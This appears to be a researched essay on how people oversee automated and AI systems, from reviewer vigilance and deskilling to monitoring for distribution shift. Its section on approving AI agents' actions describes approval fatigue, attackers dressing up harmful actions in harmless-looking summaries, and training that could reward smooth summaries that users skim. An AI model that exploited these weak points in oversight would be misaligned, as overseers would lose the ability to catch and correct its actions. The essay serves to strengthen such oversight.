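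A higher threshold can be reasonable when errors are rare. An officer with a *d′* of 1.8 who wanted to make as few mistakes in total as possible should catch 82 per cent of wrong outputs if half of all outputs were wrong, but only about a tenth of them if 2 per cent were. The shift becomes harmful when a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase or a family facing eviction. The trials in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors also probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the physicians had far more reason to be suspicious than they would have with a system that is nearly always right.

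Inattention may explain some of the misses when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses. But the researchers could not assign people to daydream, so tiredness or low motivation may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

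Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rare targets raised people's thresholds for reporting a target only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Someone who hears "correct" after nearly every "nothing here" learns how rare targets are. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the people searching for a T received none and still showed the effect. But its influence complicates the advice to re-examine a random sample of approved claims and tell officers the results. Of 50 results, about 49 would confirm that the officer was right to approve. Officers would learn more about what errors look like if the office also showed them a good number of known mistakes.

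### Out of the loop

Engineers and psychologists call it the *out-of-the-loop problem* when people who supervise an automated process are slow to notice a failure or unable to take over. They may no longer know what the system is doing and why, or they may have lost the skill to step in.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people lose awareness when they rely on automation. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves than those who had worked unaided. They had seen the relevant facts but understood less well what the facts meant for the decision.

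A benefits officer who has spent a year only watching totals may not know that the system now assumes every additional adult in a household contributes to the rent. A colleague could explain this in a few minutes. If the officer has forgotten how to work out a household's entitlement, relearning it will take much longer.

Relying on a system can also weaken error detection before skills have had time to fade. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on different forms of AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers, instead of supporting people's own reasoning, were associated with growing reliance. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

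### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

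The researchers compared the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

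The clinics' workload also rose over the same period, from 795 examinations to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that a heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

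The pattern of the decline raises further doubts. The decline was largest in the clinic with the highest initial detection rate, which fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7 per cent. An unusually high rate tends to fall in the next period even if nothing has changed. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become dangerous) found per examination stayed the same.

A change of habit is still serious if adenomas go undetected. An eye-tracking study cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, which suggests that they were waiting for its marks. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term skill *reallocation*. Doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps, which the AI does well,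 and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was a way to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

Two other studies have not found such a decline in skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

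| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (same months as with AI) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study would also have missed a decline confined to very small polyps.

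Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, occurring only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. A Japanese study makes this less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) spent three years following a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms. Among 2,356 patients examined without AI, detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them. However, ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss. The three studies show that a decline is possible, but not that it usually happens. The Polish figure alone is a weak basis for predicting how AI will affect other professions.

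### Four and a half minutes per claim

Reviewers can also miss errors because they have too little time. Suppose the benefits office cuts its ten reviewers to five and still requires them to see all 10,000 claims. Each reviewer then has 2,000 claims a month, or 100 a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no breaks, that leaves four and a half minutes per claim. If five claims a day each need a 20-minute telephone call, the other 95 get about 3.7 minutes each.

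Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of what such a cut might do. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time needed to find it. If *κ* is four minutes, officers with nine minutes per claim miss 21 of the 200 wrong outputs each month. With four and a half minutes they miss 65. Halving the time triples the misses, because the last minutes of checking catch the errors that are hardest to find.

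In the model, sensible people also check less as a system improves, because errors take longer to find. If a claim contains an error, each minute early in a check has about a one in four chance of revealing it. Only one claim in 50 contains an error, so officers find roughly one for every 200 minutes of checking. If the system got only one claim in 500 wrong, finding an error would take roughly 2,000 minutes. Once errors are rare enough, the officer could do more good with other work.

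Suppose that correcting an error saves 800 minutes of trouble later, for the office and the claimant together. The best plan is to keep checking a claim until another minute is no longer worth its cost:

| System's error rate | Best checking time per claim | Errors in 10,000 claims | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5 minutes | 200 | 50 |
| 1% | 2.8 minutes | 100 | 50 |

Halving the system's error rate saves the office a lot of time, but claimants suffer just as many errors. Further improvements reduce that number only when the error rate falls below 0.5 per cent, where checking is no longer worth doing at all.

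This calculation assumes that officers know the error rate, raise no false alarms and give the claimant's trouble as much weight as their own. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make accepting outputs a rational habit, especially where questioning them seems to bring an official more trouble than benefit. Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs, and people might respond differently. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs instead of none.

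### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before steps that could do harm. This makes the user a reviewer, usually while they are trying to do other work.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone does not show that users had stopped paying attention. If an agent makes 100 requests, one of which would delete a customer database, and the user refuses seven, the approval rate is 93 per cent whether or not the dangerous request is among the seven. Assessing how well users review requests would require knowing how often they approve those they should refuse.

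Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving individual steps to monitoring the agent and intervening. This may be a reasonable use of their time, but it requires them to notice problems without being prompted.

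According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both see a core vulnerability in *approval fatigue*, where people used to confirmation requests start to approve them without scrutiny. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing users down with requests or by presenting a harmful action in a harmless-looking summary.

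Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, few users can keep up with an agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it chooses and what each tool returns, so they take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the understanding of the project needed to find mistakes.

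Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could affect how agents are trained. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make users even less likely to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan that is already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect overload but a weaker reason to expect lasting loss of skill, for which much of their evidence consists of early studies and users' own reports. The colonoscopy results also suggest that such loss is not inevitable. The feedback loop is plausible,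 but nobody has yet demonstrated it in a deployed agent, and developers could weaken it by checking approvals against independent tests before training on them.

### Remedies and their costs

At many airports, software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and reveals that it was a test after the screener responds. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback on their misses, which they seldom get with real bags. The planted images can also be used to measure screeners' performance, but the evidence that they improve detection comes mainly from laboratories.

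Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to counter the prevalence effect, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection of rare targets was placing short bursts with many targets and feedback between longer periods with few targets and no feedback. People also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts lowered their threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from other items. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

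A daily session of ten practice files, five of them wrong, would take each of the five officers 45 minutes and leave about four minutes for each real claim. If it also raised their false alarm rate from 2 to 4 per cent, they would doubt another 196 correct outputs a month. Checking these by telephone, at ten minutes a call, would take 33 hours. The office might accept that if it meant finding more wrongly refused families. It would also have to make sure no planted refusal reached a real claimant.

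Good evidence supports using breaks and rotation to counter the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. But a rested officer still sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so breaks are less likely to remove the prevalence effect. If each officer in the benefits office took a ten-minute break every hour, the time per claim would drop from 4.5 to 3.75 minutes, unless the office hired a sixth officer. Rotating officers to other duties could avoid some of this loss, although someone who takes over an AI agent's half-finished project first has to find out what it has done.

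Van de Sande and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend regular practice without the system. The idea is sensible but largely untested. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback. For instance, officers could decide old claims from the original documents and then compare their answers with the established ones. Practising one day a month would take 5 per cent of each officer's time. In a hospital, practice might also harm some patients, since a doctor working without AI could miss a growth that it would have marked.

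Smaller caseloads are the most direct remedy for lack of time, but also the most expensive. By Lijo's formula, returning from five reviewers to ten would catch 44 more errors a month but take 100 more working days, or more than two days for each extra error caught. Choosing which claims to review would cost less than hiring more reviewers.

Extra minutes also help only if officers use them to look for errors. In Wolfe's experiments, making people respond more slowly did not help them detect more, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in threshold. To direct the extra time towards checking, the office could require officers to type the income from the payslip before they see the figure the system used. At half a minute per claim, this would take 83 hours a month. It would reveal the cleaner's misread payslip even to an officer who had stopped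 expecting errors.

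## Noticing that conditions have changed

The system gets the couriers' claims wrong because it still assumes a steady wage. Their payslips are accurate, so typing in the income from each one would not help. Somebody has to compare many cases over time to detect a change like this.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for the recorded facts of a claim and *y* for the right decision on it. P(*x*) describes how common each set of facts is, P(*y*) is the share of claims that deserve each decision, and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a decision is right given the facts. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three kinds of shift according to which of these probabilities changes.

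*Covariate shift* is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Suppose the benefits system gets 11 per cent of students' claims wrong and 1 per cent of everybody else's. When students make up 10 per cent of claimants, the overall error rate is 2 per cent. If a new campus opens and their share rises to 30 per cent, the overall error rate doubles to 4 per cent, although the system handles each student's claim as before.

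The office can see this shift without knowing any of the right decisions, because it only has to count students. It is harder to guess in advance which changes will affect the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system for hospital data. The paper found no shift in the data when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, but it did find shifts at another hospital where the numbers of two other blood tests had changed.

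*Prior probability shift* is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x*|*y*) stays the same, so people who qualify still resemble those who qualified before. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly applicants qualify. The system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them, or 60 people, and wrongly pays 3.5 per cent of the other 4,000, or 140. Then an advice centre opens, encouraging people who qualify to apply and discouraging those who don't. Of the next 10,000 applicants, 8,000 qualify. Total errors fall from 200 to 150, but wrongful refusals rise from 60 to 80. The office should probably now be more generous in doubtful cases, since more of the doubtful applicants qualify, but the system still uses the old threshold.

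The office could partly detect this kind of shift without knowing outcomes by counting refusals, which would fall from 39 to 20 per cent of claims. However, a fault that made the system wrongly approve people could produce the same fall, so the office would need to establish the right decision for at least some claims to tell which had happened.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(*y*|*x*), so the same facts now call for a different decision. For example, a new law might raise the savings limit from 10,000 to 15,000 euros without anybody updating the software. The files would look the same as last month and the system would refuse as many people, but it would be wrong to refuse anyone because of savings between the two limits. Counting inputs or outputs could not reveal this, so somebody would have to check the decisions or hear about the law. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution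 Shift* warns that such shifts can be tricky to spot. It gives the example of soft drink names, which differ across the United States, so a translation that is right in one region may be wrong in another.

Real shifts often combine different kinds of change. A courier's monthly pay now predicts the year's income less reliably, which is concept drift, and it also varies more from month to month, which changes P(*x*). The office could detect the greater variation without waiting for anyone to appeal.

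### Fifty files a day

Suppose a shift raises the system's error rate from 2 to 6 per cent. An officer who reads 50 claims a day, and spots every error, should now find three errors a day instead of one. But the number varies by chance, and the probability of finding no more than one is

0.94^50 + 50 × 0.06 × 0.94^49 ≈ 0.19.

So on about one day in five, the officer sees no more errors than on a typical day before conditions changed. A bad day is also weak evidence of a change, because even at an error rate of 2 per cent, an officer finds three or more errors about one day in thirteen. With ten officers, this happens to at least one of them on more than half of days.

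Together, the ten officers read 1,000 claims in two days. They would expect to find about 20 errors before the shift and 60 after it. The first number would rarely exceed 29 by chance, and the second would rarely fall below 45, so the office would be unlikely to confuse the two. A single officer would need a month to read 1,000 claims and would have to keep a tally.

Officers also miss errors and raise false alarms. If they catch 70 per cent of wrong outputs and doubt 10 per cent of correct ones, they will doubt 112 of 1,000 outputs before the shift and 136 after it. That increase is small enough to overlook, because false alarms make up most of both totals. The office would do better to count only confirmed errors, which would rise from 14 to 42.

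Many shifts are much smaller than this one. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care patients. Researchers built it on records from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Out of every 100 patients, about 11 had sepsis, and the model missed one more of them than it would have in the earlier years. It also raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A doctor who saw those 100 patients over several weeks would probably not notice the extra miss.

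### A failing AI and 48 listeners

A drastic failure should be easier to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI system that got steadily worse until every recommendation was wrong.

The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from the AI. The researchers told them in the instructions that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations so that they were right for 90 per cent of the first block of ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second, 50 per cent of the third and none of the fourth. Half the recordings in each block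 were normal, so in the third block the recommendations were no more accurate than random guessing. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an additional clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before answering. The others had to answer first and could then change their answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

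With the AI's recommendations, participants classified 81 per cent of recordings correctly in the first block of ten and 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have alone. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But they did worse than unaided listeners, judging by the answers that half of the participants gave before seeing the recommendation. Those first answers did not get significantly less accurate over the session, so harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the decline. Participants must have agreed with the AI 42 per cent of the time in the last block, because all its recommendations there were wrong and there were only two possible answers.

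Over the whole session, people who answered before seeing the recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw it first. In the last block, their final answers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence that answering first lowers accuracy.

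Participants' trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in their own answers fell by almost as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation became less confident even in these initial answers, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Their confidence also fell earlier than their trust did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led people to question themselves instead of the AI.

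After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

A decline in the AI's accuracy is hard to notice partly because ten recordings provide little evidence. A person who is right 75 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would expect to agree with it on about seven of the first ten recordings, five or six of the second ten, five of the third ten and two or three of the last ten. A fall from seven to five or six could easily be chance, but a fall to two or three is much less likely to be. Even so, most participants did not report noticing any decline.

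Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who have no information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. In the heart sound experiment, participants became less confident as the AI got worse, so they may have had fewer confident answers to judge it against.

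A hospital could count how often its doctors, as a group, agree with the AI. If all 24 people who answered first were right 75 per cent of the time, they would together agree with the AI on about 168 of 240 recordings in the first block and 132 in the second. That fall would be obvious from the totals. Having reviewers answer first could therefore help an organisation monitor its system even if it does not improve the reviewers' decisions.

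The experiment has several limits. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine the patient or order another test. Doctors in a hospital would have more information about each patient, but also more interruptions and less time. The AI's performance declined within a single session and always in the same order, while a real system might get worse slowly or only occasionally. The mismatched images appeared only in the block where every recommendation was wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

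Schlicker and colleagues recommend that systems display their uncertainty or explain their outputs, and that hospitals and developers monitor performance across many patients. The evidence for explanations is not encouraging. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied people working with AI on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases. They concluded that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases and improve their performance only a little.

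### Reacting too little and too much

People can also believe conditions have changed when they haven't. Massey and Wu (2005) studied both mistakes in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, using coloured balls. A computer drew from an urn of mostly red balls and might at some point switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. In the first experiment, 40 people saw series of ten balls and estimated after each ball how likely it was that the switch had happened. They knew what each urn contained and the chance of a switch before each draw.

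A blue ball can mean very different things depending on the setting. Suppose the first ball is blue. If nine tenths of the balls in each urn are its main colour, and the chance of a switch is 20 per cent, the odds that the switch has happened are

(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.25,

which is a probability of 69 per cent. If only six tenths are the main colour and the chance of a switch is 2 per cent, the odds are

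(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.03,

or a probability of 3 per cent. Even three blue balls in a row would raise it only to 13 per cent.

People took some account of these differences, but not enough. When switches were frequent and signals clear, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by only 12. When switches were rare and signals unclear, their estimates rose by 2 points instead of 6. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations tested, and their reactions fell furthest short where switches were most likely and signals clearest.

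In another experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball, so they should have started predicting blue once a switch became more likely than not. When switches were frequent and signals clear, they waited until the probability of a switch had reached 90 per cent on average. When switches were rare and signals unclear, they started predicting blue when that probability was only 11 per cent on average. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, because people respond mainly to the signal and not enough to the system that produced it. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment, in which the evidence justified nearly the same final estimate in every setting, so random mistakes in people's estimates do not fully explain it.

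When a benefits officer finds three errors in a day, the signal is unclear, and real changes in the error rate are rare. Three errors are about four times as likely at an error rate of 6 per cent as at 2 per cent. If a rise of this size begins on one working day in 200, the odds that one began that day are only about 1 to 50. That may justify checking more claims but not stopping the system. People tend to react too slowly where changes are frequent and easy to detect, as they are for a programmer whose coding agent gets a new model every few weeks and whose tests fail clearly when something breaks.

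The participants in the heart sound study reacted too little even though their signals were unclear. But nobody had told them to expect a change, while the people watching the coloured balls knew exactly how likely one was. System neglect also predicts only under which conditions people will react more or less strongly relative to what the evidence justifies, not whether they will react too little or too much overall.

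### The cumulative sum test

A simple running count can take account of how often errors occur normally, which people tend to neglect. The statistician E. S. Page published the method, known as the *cumulative sum test*, in 1954 for inspecting the output of industrial processes. The benefits office could use it as follows:

1. Each week, re-examine 100 claims chosen at random and count the wrong decisions. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the office would expect two.
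2. Subtract a reference value that lies between the normal count and the count the office wants to detect. To detect a rise to six errors, the office could subtract four.
3. Add the result to the running total from the week before. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Investigate when the total reaches a chosen limit, which in this example is also four.

In symbols, the new total is max(0, old total + errors − 4). Suppose the error rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent at the start of week 5:

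| Week | Wrong decisions in 100 claims | Minus 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | +3 | 6: investigate |

Weeks 3 and 5 both had five errors. After week 3 the count fell and the total returned to zero, while after week 5 the excess built up. Setting negative totals to zero prevents a long run of good weeks from building up a negative total that could hide a later shift.

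With these settings, the test would give a false alarm less than once in ten years on average, and would detect a rise to 6 per cent after two to three weeks. A simpler rule, to investigate any week with eight or more errors, would take about four weeks to detect such a rise and would have missed the shift in this example.

The test takes longer to detect smaller shifts. The couriers' new pay raises the error rate only to 3.5 per cent. The cumulative sum test would take about 16 weeks to detect that rise, and the simpler rule about 37. The office could shorten the delay by lowering the reference value to three, but would then get more false alarms. It could also re-examine more claims, but at half an hour each, the current 100 a week already take 50 hours, more than one officer's working week.

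### Late and missing outcomes

The cumulative sum test requires data on which decisions were wrong. If claimants take eight weeks to send the documents that show this, the result for week 8 arrives in week 16. A rise in the error rate from 2 to 6 per cent means 400 more wrong decisions a month, so more than 700 extra wrong decisions would be made during the delay alone.

Some outcomes never become known. For example, a person whom the system wrongly refuses may move in with relatives and never appeal. Chen, Zaharia and Zou note that people who monitor a model often have no outcomes for the new data, which makes its performance very difficult to estimate because the data can change in so many ways. Their method assumes that the outcomes and only a few of the recorded features shift together. Such an assumption makes an estimate possible, but the estimate may be wrong if the assumption is false.

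While an office waits for outcomes, it can monitor figures that are available immediately, such as the mix of claimants, the share of refusals and the share of outputs that officers override. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used a rolling 14-day window for such monitoring. A shift in these figures shows that something has changed, but not necessarily that errors have increased. Concept drift can also increase errors without affecting any of these figures.

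Even prompt and complete feedback on outcomes can mislead people, because their own decisions affect what they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whichever label they had. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient recovered.

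The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. This difference arises only because the physicians treated more patients in the first group, but it seems to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, a physician would have to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often whatever their label.

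In a second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that had no effect, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. They still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. Total recoveries were the same in both groups this time, so the physicians may have paid most attention to cases where a patient took the drug and recovered. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues found that physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

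The labels were wrong from the start, so these experiments test whether people learn from evidence against a system, not whether they notice that a good system has become worse. The patient descriptions also included no medical history or other details that might have made a physician suspicious. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed it had.

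A benefits office could make the same mistake by checking mainly the claims its system rates as risky. It would find most of its errors among those claims because it had looked there, and might conclude that the ratings were still accurate. The weekly sample for the cumulative sum test avoids this problem because it is random.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. The software company Epic Systems had developed the model behind the alert, and many American hospitals used it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient had become much more likely to have the new virus, so the model raised false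 alarms.

The first warning came from nurses, who reported that there were too many alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, which had the authority to act on such reports, paused them between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. Later, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how many alerts the same model had generated at Michigan and elsewhere:

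| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The counts support what the nurses had reported. One week after the first case, the number of alerts had fallen slightly because the hospitals were emptying, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, so a chart of total alerts would have shown the change later than a chart of the share.

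The nurses' reports and the counts don't show how many alerts were false, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and a larger share might have needed an alert. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so some of the additional alerts may have been justified. Even accurate alerts can be a burden when there aren't enough staff to respond, and procedures designed for bacterial sepsis might not suit a patient with COVID-19.

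The alert also missed sepsis cases, which was much harder for nurses to notice than an alarm that sounded too often. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019 found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases. This was before the pandemic, so COVID-19 was not the cause. Staff have nothing to react to when an alarm stays silent, so finding the misses required comparing the model's predictions with the patients' later diagnoses.

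Finlayson and colleagues propose dividing the work between frontline staff and a committee. A doctor can report that a ward is seeing a different kind of patient, that colleagues have begun to record a diagnosis differently, or that a model's predictions no longer seem sensible. For example, after a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests, and doctors will hear the reason from them. The committee can track the model's accuracy, compare current patients with those in the data used to build it, and check planned software updates for changes in how the hospital records data. Their letter does not test whether hospitals that follow these recommendations detect shifts sooner. But the proposed division fits what happened in Michigan, where the nurses noticed the burden of the alerts and only later research revealed the missed cases.

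Officers' reports could also help the benefits office interpret its statistics. Suppose the office compares each month's refusals with the previous year's for 200 employers, and flags any employer with a difference so large that it would occur by chance only one time in twenty. It would flag about ten employers a month even if nothing had changed, and investigating all of them would take time. If an officer has heard from a courier that the delivery firm now pays by the parcel, the office knows which of the flagged employers to investigate first. It can then use the monthly figures to see how many other couriers the system has refused since the firm changed their pay.

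## Choosing which cases a person sees

An officer who has heard about the couriers' pay knows which refusals to open first, but usually nobody has such a tip, and an office that can't review everything still has to choose. Suppose the benefits office now has only one officer to review outputs before they take effect. At 18 minutes per claim, that officer can review 500 of the 10,000 claims in a month of 150 working hours. A random 500 would contain about 10 of the 200 wrong outputs. A better way of choosing, or *routing*, can find many more errors with the same number of reviews.

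### Fixed triggers

The simplest method is a list of rules for sending claims to an officer. The office might refer every claim in which the payslip and the tax record don't match, or every refusal for excess savings in which a single deposit makes up most of the balance. The deposit rule would catch the widow's claim, but the office would probably think of that rule only after seeing a case like hers. These rules need no past data, and officers and claimants can understand them. They can also take into account how serious a mistake would be, for instance by referring every refusal of a family that faces eviction.

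Triggers give the office little control over the number of referrals. A rule that referred every refusal would send about 3,900 claims a month to an officer who has time for 500. Narrow rules can still prevent many errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes an American state that planned to check some food benefit claims before paying them. The state projected from past data that three simple rules for choosing claims would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter. Experienced staff needed less than five minutes per claim when they checked only income.

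### Withholding a decision

A system that produces confidence scores can decide the claims it is most likely to get right and leave the others to a person. Researchers call this *selective prediction*, or prediction with a reject option. The standard rule for it comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let the cost of a wrong decision be 1, the cost of a review *c*, and the probability that the output is correct *p*. Letting the output stand costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should withhold its decision whenever

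1 − *p* ≥ *c*.

If a wrong decision causes 800 minutes of trouble and a review takes 18 minutes, *c* is 18 ÷ 800, or 0.0225, so the system should refer every claim with a confidence score of 97.75 per cent or less. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule in terms of expected loss, so it also works when some errors are worse than others. If a wrongful refusal causes 1,600 minutes of trouble and a wrongful payment causes 400, the system should refer refusals at 98.9 per cent confidence or below, but payments only at 95.5 per cent or below.

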